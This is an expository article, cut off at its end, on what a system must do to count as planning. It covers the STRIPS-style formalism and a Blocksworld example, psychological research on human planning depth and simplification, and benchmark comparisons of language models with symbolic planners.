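# What a System Must Do to Count as Planning

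## The planning problem and the dispute about language models

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Planning programs go back at least to 1971, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute built STRIPS. The field still uses its way of describing actions. Engineers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to continue text, and nobody wrote a planning procedure into them. Since about 2022, researchers have argued over whether these models can plan. They disagree about both what the models do and what should count as planning.

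### Planning problems and valid plans

Most tests in this dispute use classical planning problems, in which every action has exactly one outcome and the system knows the initial state completely. Such a problem has four parts, ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is a set of facts that can each be true or false, and A is a set of actions. The initial state I contains the facts that are true at the start, and the goal G contains the facts that must be true at the end.

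A state is simply the set of facts that hold at some moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. Each action *a* comes with three sets of facts. Its preconditions, pre(*a*), must all hold before anyone can carry it out. Its add effects, add(*a*), become true, and its delete effects, del(*a*), become false. So *a* is applicable in a state *s* exactly when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and carrying it out produces the next state

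γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

In words: strike out the deleted facts, write in the added ones, and leave everything else alone.

A proposed plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ produces a sequence of states that starts from *s*₀ = I, with each later state computed from the one before it by *s*ᵢ = γ(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ). The plan is valid if pre(*a*ᵢ) ⊆ *s*ᵢ₋₁ for every *i* and G ⊆ *s*ₙ, which means that each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last one. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) uses this simple version. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) adds negative preconditions (facts that must be false before an action can happen), which the example below doesn't need. A plan can be valid even if it is longer than necessary.

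Checking a plan is a very different task from finding one. A verifier, a program that checks proposed plans, only has to go through the sequence once, updating the state at each step. Deciding whether any valid plan exists is, in general, PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Some families of planning problems are far easier, including the best-known test family.

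Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a problem into two files. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the possible facts about them and the actions. The task file gives the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Planning programs such as LAMA and Fast Downward compute a plan from these files, which verifiers also read.

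### A three-block example

The standard test domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form given stacks. A block is clear if nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. The domain has four actions, shown here as *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) described them to the models it tested.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
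|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x clear, x on the table, hand empty | holding x | x clear, x on the table, hand empty |
| put down x | holding x | x clear, x on the table, hand empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

In a simple example with three blocks, C sits on A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Even this small problem has 16 possible facts and therefore 65,536 sets of facts, but only 22 of those sets describe situations that the four actions can bring about. Most of the rest describe impossible arrangements, such as C on A while A is on C. The following plan reaches the goal in six actions.

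| Step | Action | Positions afterwards | Hand | Clear blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (initial state) | C on A; A and B on the table | empty | B, C |
| 1 | unstack C from A | A and B on the table | holding C | A, B |
| 2 | put down C | A, B and C on the table | empty | A, B, C |
| 3 | pick up B | A and C on the table | holding B | A, C |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table | empty | A, B |
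| 5 | pick up A | B on C; C on the table | holding A | B |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on the table | empty | A |

The plan is valid because every action's preconditions hold in the row above it and the last row contains both goal facts. No shorter plan would work, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

The order matters. Suppose a system takes the goal one piece at a time and begins with "A on B". It unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. Half the goal now holds. To get B onto C, the hand must pick up B, but B is no longer clear because A is on top of it. The system has to take A off again, which undoes the finished half. If it unstacks A, puts it down and then follows steps 3 to 6 as before, the result is a valid plan of ten actions, including four unnecessary ones that move A onto B and back to the table.

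Starting with "B on C" also fails if the system takes the shortest way to it. The hand can pick up B and stack it on C, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a three-block tower and cannot move until B comes off. A system that takes the shortest way to either half of the goal therefore has to undo that half later. The six-action plan works because it alternates between the two halves. It clears A, which only "A on B" requires, then stacks B on C, and finally stacks A on B. Researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose doctoral work described it as a weakness of early 1970s planning programs, which tended to finish one part of a goal before starting the next.

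The four-action plan "pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B" fails at the third action, because C is still on A. Anyone who pictures only the finished tower may miss the error. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem with tests that check only whether a system completed its task. Such tests can pass a run that reached the goal through an illegal action, and they don't distinguish a failed run that broke one precondition from one that never came close.

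Valmeekam and colleagues divide planning in the world into discovering which actions are available, with their conditions and effects, and putting a suitable selection of them in order. A classical planning problem leaves out the discovery by specifying the actions in advance, so Blocksworld tests almost nothing but the ordering. Someone planning a wedding, by contrast, has to know that caterers need booking before worrying about whether the booking clashes with anything. Language models have learned many such facts from training on much of the written web.

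### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. A reasoning model is a language model with further training that leads it to write a long intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before its answer. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), which objects to calling such text "thinking", describes the usual recipe. The model receives a question and writes intermediate tokens followed by a marked-off answer. A formal checker tests the answer but not the trace, and training then makes sequences that end in correct answers more likely and the others less likely. The model computes later tokens from all the text so far, including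 the trace, so a model that has written "A is now clear" can use that fact. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) credits models trained this way with exploring different ideas, double-checking their steps and correcting their own mistakes.

In the three-block example, the model therefore writes "unstack C from A" one word at a time, before any of the later actions exist as text. The procedure doesn't require the model to have selected the plan's ending by then, but it could have, since its hidden activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to each token) might already carry information about the ending. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls planning explicit when its representations are model outputs and implicit when they are part of the hidden activations. Implicit planning is also called latent planning.

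### Product, process and range

"Can it plan?" can be a question about the plan a system produces, the process that produced the plan, or the range of problems the system can plan for, across different kinds, sizes and wordings. People switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, and much of the argument about language models comes from this switching.

A verifier can confirm that the three-block plan works, but not how it was produced. A program that compared many possible sequences would produce the same six actions, and so would one that had stored the answer. A program could also produce them without comparing sequences by following a well-known recipe for Blocksworld, which is to put every block on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom up.

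The range of problems a system can solve somewhat narrows the possible explanations for its success. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, so a table of 156 stored answers would cover every problem of turning one arrangement into a different one. Ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements, and the table would need more than three quadrillion entries. A system that handles arbitrary ten-block problems is therefore not reading from such a table. It may still be following the recipe, and counting the problems it solves can't settle whether following a recipe is planning.

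A reasoning trace can be unreliable evidence of how a model reached its answer, even though it looks like direct evidence. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from noughts and crosses. The board held two crosses and one nought, with six squares empty. The model's trace counted two noughts and one empty square, yet the model chose an optimal move. Some other moves on that board would have let the opponent force a win, so the choice mattered. The model did not get its move from the position described in the trace, and the example doesn't show how it did choose the move.

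Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and a persistent critic of claims that language models can plan, distinguished the product of planning from the process in a 2023 post for Communications of the ACM. He allowed that more fine-tuning (further training on solved examples) might well raise the models' scores. But in his view it would only turn the planning task into approximate retrieval from memory, so higher scores would not prove that the models can plan. Someone who cares only about the product would find this objection baffling, since the plans would still be valid.

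### The dispute

*Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), the best-known statement of the negative side, argues that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves. It recommends using them to propose candidate plans to external verifiers, which can guarantee that any plan the system outputs is correct. The models tested were from 2023 and early 2024, before reasoning models.

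On the other side, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised May 2026) concludes that frontier models "might finally be able to plan", after the best of them solved more of the test problems than the strongest planning program did. The paper adds that the question of whether language models can plan is "settling".

The dispute is not settled for everyone. *Planning in the LLM Era*, by Katz, Kokel and colleagues, still describes the early practice of asking a model for a whole plan in one go as inherently unsound and incomplete, an objection that only a proof could answer, however high the success rate. Ten of the 50 tasks set by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had no valid plan, and their systems recognised this in under 10% of attempts. One of their four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model well behind the frontier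 by 2026, so the figure is a weak guide to the best systems. Kambhampati's group now credits reasoning models with leading the recent advances in planning, but its 2025 paper still denies that the traces give users a view of any thinking behind the answers.

These researchers agree on what a valid plan is. Kambhampati's group and Corrêa's even check plans with the same program, VAL. But they have no agreed account of what a system must do, beyond producing some valid plans, to count as planning. Researchers use six criteria, some stated outright and others implicit in how they design their tests.

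- A system plans if it reliably produces valid plans, by whatever means.
- A system plans only if its method guarantees the results, so that every plan it returns is valid (soundness) and, in the stricter form, it finds a plan whenever one exists (completeness).
- A system plans only if it copes with unfamiliar problems, including old problems under obfuscation, where the tester swaps the meaningful names for misleading or random ones and keeps the structure.
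- A system plans only if it searches ahead, generating and comparing alternative courses of action before it settles on one.
- A system plans if it fits earlier steps to a later goal, as when Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, look for models that select a later word in advance and write towards it.
- A system plans only if it commits to a course of action, so that what it has decided shapes what it goes on to do.

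## How people plan and how psychologists define planning

Everyone agrees that people can plan, so any criterion for planning must count at least some of what they do as planning. Psychologists have studied human planning since the 1950s, and their definitions differ about as much as the six criteria do. They have also measured how far ahead people look, what they ignore, and how often their plans fail.

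### From controlling behaviour to simulating outcomes

George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram gave one of the earliest and broadest definitions in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). They defined a plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism that can control the order" in which it performs a sequence of operations, much as a program does for a computer. Their basic unit is a loop called TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. A person hammering a nail tests whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes it if it isn't, tests again, and stops once it is. Each strike contains smaller loops for lifting and lowering the hammer, and this nesting makes the process hierarchical.

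Miller and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on where a plan came from. A cook who follows a memorised recipe has a plan, and they treated even instincts as inherited plans. So a person who solves every Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and building up from there also has a plan. The definition excludes chains of reflexes, in which each movement triggers the next and nothing controls the overall order. But it defines a plan, not planning, and a person can have a plan in this sense without working one out.

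Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were more interested in the working out. In the late 1950s they and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program whose steps Newell and Simon compared with transcripts of people thinking aloud over logic problems. Its main method was means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick out a difference.
2. Choose an action that reduces that kind of difference.
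3. If the action isn't possible yet, make its missing preconditions the new goal and return to step 1.

Their everyday example is a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start without a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so the parent's first step is to contact the shop.

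Newell and Simon offered means-ends analysis as a method, not as a definition of planning. Under a definition based on it, anyone who reasons back from a goal to something they can do now would be planning. That definition would exclude the cook with the recipe and a chess player who only imagines moves forward from the current position. Means-ends analysis also works poorly when the differences interfere with one another, as in the Sussman anomaly.

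Newell and Simon also described heuristic search, which is closer to what the chess player does. In Ho, Abel and colleagues' summary (*People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, 2021), the player starts from a full representation of the board and the rules, then simulates and evaluates possible sequences of moves to find one likely to lead to checkmate.

Barbara Hayes-Roth and Frederick Hayes-Roth (1979), in *A Cognitive Model of Planning*, defined planning as deciding in advance on a course of action aimed at some goal, and treated supervising the plan while carrying it out as a separate stage. Their participants received a map of a fictional town and a list of errands, too many for the time available, and thought aloud while they planned the day. The participants planned in a way the Hayes-Roths called opportunistic, moving back and forth between details and the overall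 plan instead of drawing up an outline and then filling it in. Someone might rank the errands by importance, notice that two shops were close together, settle that detail at once, and then change the whole route to suit it.

Their definition covers plans that are messy, partial and often revised, as long as the decisions come before the actions. It excludes improvising, where a person decides each step only on reaching it. The errand task also requires the planner to choose which goals to give up, which a classical planning problem does not.

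Current work in cognitive science mostly uses a narrower definition. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and choosing the one with the highest expected value. Under this definition, the cook with the recipe no longer counts as planning, and neither does anyone acting from habit. Taken literally, it would also exclude a person who stops at the first plan that seems good enough.

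Psychologists have tried to separate simulation from habit with the two-step task. Each first choice usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to the other pair. The player then chooses from that pair and may win money. Suppose a first choice leads to its less usual pair and the player wins. A player acting purely from habit would tend to repeat that first choice, because it paid off. A player who simulates would switch, because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the winning pair. People's choices show a mixture of the two. Kuperwajs and colleagues add that more sophisticated forms of habit learning can also produce the choices that researchers had taken as signs of simulation.

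Kuperwajs and colleagues describe other cases that don't fit the definition neatly. A person might store long-range predictions about where each choice tends to lead, called a successor representation, and combine them with what is currently valuable. This allows a quick response when the rewards change, without step-by-step simulation. They place this method at one end of a continuum and simulating one transition at a time at the other, and they allow that some tasks may require planning but not tree search.

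How the brain plans is still fairly uncertain. Mattar and Lengyel (2022), in *Planning in the brain*, reviewed recordings and behaviour from several species and found signs of planning that is "focused, depth-limited, and serial". The brain seems to represent a few promising futures one at a time, each only a limited number of steps ahead. They judged the data too sparse to specify the algorithm in more detail. According to *The Neuroscience of Planning*, by the medical-education service Omnicuris, a 2026 review by Mattar and a colleague moves further from the idea of planning as search and treats it as a family of learning processes.

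### How far ahead people look

With *K* options at each of *N* steps, there are *K*ᴺ possible sequences. In chess, with about 30 moves available at each turn, two moves by each player give about 810,000 possible sequences. Nobody examines them all, so researchers study how many steps ahead people look and which sequences they skip.

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed answer in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They studied people playing a game that is harder than noughts and crosses but easier to model than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions. The researchers could not observe planning directly, so they fitted a computer model of planning to each person's moves.

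The model scores a position by counting useful patterns of pieces. It repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best, assuming the opponent will also choose well, and drops moves that score badly. It makes errors because it adds noise to the scores and randomly overlooks some patterns. Fitted to 40 people, it predicted about 41% of moves that the researchers had held back from the fitting. It also partly predicted how long people took and where they looked. Versions without search did worse.

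Planning depth here means the number of moves, by both sides, in the best line the model has found when it stops. The best fits had depths of 4 to 6 moves. Thirty people then played over five sessions, and their depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by about 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a phone app who had each played at least 100 games.

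The figure of 4 to 6 is higher than players' own reports and earlier estimates, and the model's later moves are much vaguer than its first few. The model also stops searching at a random point, so it often continues after its choice has stopped changing. With a more sensible stopping rule, the estimated depth is lower but still increases with practice, so the increase is a firmer result than the figure itself.

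Searching deeper doesn't always improve play. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time searched deeper but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the gain.

Chess researchers have argued since the 1940s over whether experts search further ahead or recognise more patterns. Adriaan de Groot asked players to narrate their thinking and found no difference between stronger and weaker players' accounts, but the stronger players were better at rebuilding a position from memory. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon found that this advantage depended on the pieces being in a legal arrangement, which suggested that experts store familiar patterns. As evidence for search, Kuperwajs and colleagues cite experiments that aimed to disrupt search without affecting recognition, in which time pressure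 or counting backwards hurt experts more than novices.

Gobet and Waters (2023) acknowledge in their commentary, *Searching for answers*, that the four-in-a-row study adds evidence for search. But experienced players in that study were also better at remembering the patterns that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper recognition lets people evaluate more positions in the same time, so it may be partly why experienced players search deeper.

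People may not have one typical planning depth. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in problems that required looking one to eight steps ahead. At each level of difficulty, their opening moves best matched those of a simulated planner with just enough depth for the problem. People may look less far ahead in a new game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes a model of newcomers with simpler evaluation and shallower search than a model of experts, which searches about five moves deep. People also choose when to think longer. In a study of more than 12 million online chess games, which Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, players spent more time on positions where calculation was more useful, and this tendency was greater in strong players.

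### Which futures people skip

People sometimes stop following a branch for a poor reason. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and each move won or lost the volunteer a fixed amount. On each trial the volunteers had two to eight moves to earn as much as possible, and on half the trials they had to choose the whole sequence before moving.

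Certain moves incurred a large loss but opened the way to a gain of 140. The large loss was 70 in one group, 100 in another and 140 in a third. In the 70 group, taking the loss and then the gain left a person 70 ahead. In the 140 group, the loss and gain cancelled out, and an equally good route always avoided the loss. Giving up on a branch at a large loss therefore reduced a person's total in the 70 group but not in the 140 group.

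Huys and colleagues compared several models of how the volunteers chose. A model that evaluated every sequence to the end matched 77% of choices. The best model, which matched 91%, used one probability of abandoning a branch after a large loss and another after any other move. The probability was higher after a large loss in 40 of the 46 volunteers. The groups did not differ reliably in how readily they pruned, even when pruning cost them money. The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but the pruning remained once the models allowed for that, so dislike of losses alone didn't explain it.

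In small problems, people could accept an early loss to reach a later gain, but they tended to miss the same opportunity when it came later in a longer sequence. Habit also interfered. People lost 20 by moving to one box, but the move was usually worthwhile because it led to the large gain. When they had only one move left, they could not reach that gain and would have gained 20 by choosing the alternative, but they still moved to the box about 40% of the time.

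### What people leave out of the problem

All of this assumes that people have the whole problem in mind and economise on search. Ho and colleagues propose that they simplify the problem first. In their experiments, people steered a dot through mazes with several obstacles, all of them visible. The theory gives each possible simplification *c*, meaning the set of obstacles a person bears in mind, a value:

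VOR(*c*) = *U*(π_*c*) − |*c*|

Here π_*c* is the best plan for a maze that contains only the obstacles in *c*. *U*(π_*c*) is that plan's score in the real maze, where each step subtracts one point, and |*c*| is the number of obstacles in the set. Roughly, an obstacle is worth considering only if considering it saves more than one step.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven movable obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings followed the theory's predictions. Since people may not report their awareness accurately, Ho and colleagues also ran a memory test with 78 people. Some obstacles in this test lay far from the best route but mattered for choosing it, and people remembered these better than irrelevant ones.

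Ho and colleagues used two control groups to test whether people just remember whatever they happen to look at or pass. One group saw the same patterns without having to plan, and the other followed a trail of markers along a route an earlier participant had taken. The theory still explained part of the planners' memory after the researchers allowed for both groups' answers. It also held up against ten alternative explanations, including ordinary search that merely leaves some obstacles unexamined.

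A plan made this way can work as the person imagines it but fail when they carry it out. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone who plans how to drag a coffee table across a living room, ignores the couch, and backs into it.

The theory defines the best simplification but doesn't explain how people find it. Ho and colleagues computed their predictions by solving each maze with every possible set of its obstacles. A maze with seven obstacles has 128 versions, and solving them all takes far more work than solving the full maze once. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a procedure that requires less computation. A person starts simulating with very little in mind, uses the simulation to decide where to look next, and adds an object to the mental model only when that search shows it is relevant. Their model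 makes useful predictions while representing only a small part of the scene.

### People on Blocksworld

The best-known comparison between people and language models on a classical planning problem is a small study by Valmeekam and colleagues. They gave each of 50 people one Blocksworld problem with three to five blocks, drawn at random from the set they used for the models. Participants first read the same description of the actions as the models and worked through an example. They then wrote a plan in their own words and translated it into actions chosen from a list. Participants received a bonus if their plan was valid.

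Thirty-nine of the 50 people (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, though nobody had asked for the shortest. GPT-4, the best model in the study, solved about a third of the problems. The human figure is rough because only 50 people were tested, on one problem each. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 87%.

All 11 failed plans were inexecutable because each contained an impossible action, as in the four-action plan that tries to pick up A from under C. Valmeekam and colleagues checked the written versions by hand in case the translation had introduced a mistake. In their second study, 10 of 49 people working without help failed, again all with inexecutable plans. Nobody in these two groups wrote a plan that could be carried out but didn't reach the goal. This suggests that people lost track of the blocks rather than the goal, though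 the results don't show which actions went wrong.

Another 48 people in the second study saw a plan that GPT-4 had suggested. Fifteen of them failed, and two submitted an incorrect suggestion as their own answer. Their accuracy did not differ statistically significantly from that of the unaided group.

### The same problem with a different story

The wording of a problem can greatly affect how hard people find it, even when its structure stays the same. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985), Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon studied versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a solver moves discs of different sizes between three pegs. In some versions, three monsters of different sizes hold crystal globes, and the solver either passes the globes between monsters or makes them shrink and grow, depending on the version.

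| | Pegs and discs | Passing globes | Changing globes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A move | Shift a disc to another peg | Pass a globe to another monster | Change the size of a monster's globe |
| What can move | The smallest disc on a peg | The largest globe a monster holds | Among globes of equal size, the one with the largest monster |
| What the rules forbid | Placing a disc on a smaller one | Passing a globe to a monster with a larger one | Matching the size of a larger monster's globe |

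Each version has 27 possible arrangements, connected by moves in exactly the same way, so a planning program given them in formal terms would face the same problem three times. But people took about twice as long to solve the version about changing globes as the one about passing them. Across all the versions in the study, the hardest took 16 times as long on average as the easiest.

Kotovsky and colleagues traced the difference to the effort of applying the rules, not to the number of possible arrangements, which never changed. A solver can check whether a disc can move by looking at the peg, but to check whether a globe can grow, the solver has to compare the sizes of the globes and of the monsters that hold them and imagine the result. That leaves less working memory for thinking ahead.

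The timing of the moves fits this explanation. People typically spent most of their time exploring, often ending up no closer to the goal than when they started, and then went almost straight to the solution. The quick final run began once they could plan two moves together, such as clearing an obstruction and then moving the piece behind it. They took much longer to reach that point in the harder versions.

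## The view that planning is reliably producing valid plans

By the simplest of the six criteria, a system plans if it reliably produces valid plans, whether it searches, follows a recipe or recognises a familiar pattern. On this view, a person who starts every Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table is planning, and so is a language model that does the same.

### The case for judging by output

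Planning researchers have judged their own programs this way since 1998, when they held the first International Planning Competition. Every program gets the same problems, with limits on time and memory, and the basic score is coverage, the number of problems it solves. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) reran 29 past entrants on 42 domains. They compared the programs by coverage because it was the only measure they were all designed to maximise, although later competitions also scored speed and plan quality. The field calls all of these programs planners, though they work in very different ways. BlackBox translates a planning problem into a problem in logic, LAMA searches using facts that any valid plan must make true at some point, and Fast Downward Stone Soup runs a collection of other planning methods one after another.

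A user who needs a delivery schedule wants one that works. If it does, they seem to have little reason to mind that the system found it by recognising a similar problem.

Output is also much easier to check than process, which researchers usually have to infer, as they do when they estimate how far ahead people look. Judging by output lets them give the same test to people, programs and language models without first understanding how any of them work.

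Even people who score planning programs pay some attention to method. Lequen and colleagues left out a family of programs called SGPlan because its 2008 entry relied on knowledge about specific domains, which they confirmed by reading the source code. They objected that this was unfair, not that the plans were invalid. A program with built-in knowledge of the test domains can do well on them and badly on a new one, so its score is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Someone who judges by output can accept this reasoning, because the method matters here only as evidence of which other problems the program would solve.

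### Frontier models on competition problems

If planning means reliably producing valid plans, the strongest evidence that language models can plan comes from Corrêa and colleagues. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Many of the tasks were large. The Blocksworld tasks had 5 to 477 blocks, while PlanBench, the test set most earlier studies used, stops at 5 blocks and 16-step plans.

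Each model received the PDDL domain and task files, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it couldn't write a planning program and run it. A task counted as solved only if the verifier accepted the plan. For comparison, three planning programs (LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu) had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

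The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. The obfuscated versions replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to the planning programs.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Scorpion Maidu | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rearrange blocks) | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 | 29 | 28 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 | 23 | 18 |
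| Floortile (paint a floor pattern) | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 21 | 10 |
| Miconic (run an elevator) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 | 45 | 45 |
| Rovers (coordinate planetary rovers) | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 31 | 34 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 | 22 | 21 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 15 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 | 33 | 33 |
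| **Total out of 360** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** | **234** | **204** |

Of the 360 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more than Scorpion Maidu, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. Progress was fast. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, and GPT-4.1, released a few months before GPT-5, solved 20.

Gemini's overall lead over Scorpion Maidu depended on one domain, Childsnack, without which it would have trailed by 201 to 211. It won in four domains and lost in the other four. Its biggest leads came in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, while in Rovers it solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu. It's fair to conclude that the best model was comparable to the best planning programs, with different strengths, but not that it was better at planning in general.

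Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when they were obfuscated, while GPT-5 solved 53 fewer, about a quarter of its total. In earlier tests, obfuscation had made language models fail almost completely. Gemini wrote much longer reasoning traces for the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Gemini's traces show that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid) and Transport from their structure alone, even with every name replaced. It never recognised the other four domains. In the domains it recognised, it might have drawn on solutions it had seen in training. But its score fell by seven tasks in those domains and by seven in the others, so recognition probably doesn't explain why its total stayed high.

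The models also needed far more computing resources than the planning programs, which ran on a single processor core, often for seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. In an invited talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Jendrik Seipp, who worked on the study, said that using a language model as the planner is "rarely the best choice" and recommended having the model write parts of a planning program instead. The difference in resources matters a great deal to anyone choosing a tool, but it doesn't affect whether the models meet the criterion, which sets no limit on computation.

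### Results from newer models

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) now includes models tested between June and September 2026. Its problems are much smaller than the competition tasks, and their shortest plans average fewer than ten actions. Given the problems in PDDL, GPT 6 Sol solved every Blocksworld and Satellite problem and 96% of those in an elevator domain. Claude Opus 4.8 solved between 50% and 99% of the PDDL problems, depending on the domain.

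Overall, though, they conclude that language models remain "far from the reliability of symbolic planners", and 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule at the first action. These results cover all eight models, including several small ones, and all four types of prompt, three of them in English.

Some of the results with English prompts seem to come from faults in the test. GPT 6 Sol solved all the three-block problems with every type of prompt. On the set with more blocks, it scored 100% with PDDL and 100% with an English prompt that asked it to track the state, but zero with the two simpler English prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored zero when the English prompt included one solved example, and the figures for all three models were identical to two decimal places on all twelve measures. Three models from different companies are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way.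 They may well have solved the problems described in the prompts, while the verifier checked their plans against different problems. That would also explain why so many plans failed at the first action.

Judging a system by its output still requires interpretation, because someone has to decide what the system was asked and what it answered. Armony and colleagues discarded 5,479 of the 16,000 expected plans because the model had produced nothing, run out of time, or written something their software couldn't read as a plan. A stricter count would treat at least some of those as failures.

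A model's success on formal problems may not carry over to other kinds of planning. *MindTopo* (2026) tests planning in topological puzzles, which depend more on how things connect than on their exact shapes. GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks. On the easy level, it scored 81.9% and people scored 99.9%.

### What "reliably" means

No system in the competition study was reliable across the whole set of tasks. Scorpion Maidu solved 65% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68%, but nobody takes Scorpion Maidu's score as a sign that it can't plan. A test that ranks strong programs has to include problems that many of them fail. So a claim that a system plans reliably is incomplete unless it specifies the domains and the size of the problems, since a system could solve almost every problem with ten blocks and almost none with 400.

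People often argue that language models cannot be reliable on long plans. Suppose each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A plan is valid only if every step is right, so a plan of *n* steps is valid with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Steps in the plan | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 | *p* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

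A system that gets 99 steps in 100 right would therefore produce a valid 100-step plan only about 37% of the time. The argument is right that one bad step is enough to ruin a plan. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests of older models, 89% of the failed plans for solvable tasks contained at least one impossible action. When the best of those models wrote a plan that could be carried out, the plan nearly always reached the goal.

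If the formula holds, recent models must have a very high *p*. The longest valid plan in the competition study was GPT-5's, a 1,729-step plan for running an elevator. With *p* = 0.99, the chance of getting through that many steps is about one in 35 million. Luck may have played some part, since this was the longest plan from a few thousand attempts, but that is far too few attempts to make such an unlikely success plausible. For an even chance of success, *p* would have to be about 0.9996.

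The formula is doubtful, though, because it assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) provide data to test this assumption in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 33 Blocksworld problems in which the number of towers, their height and the number of blocks in the goal increased together. Gemini solved the first 15, whose shortest plans ranged from 22 to 422 steps. It failed the next problem, solved one that needed 536 steps, and then failed all 16 longer problems.

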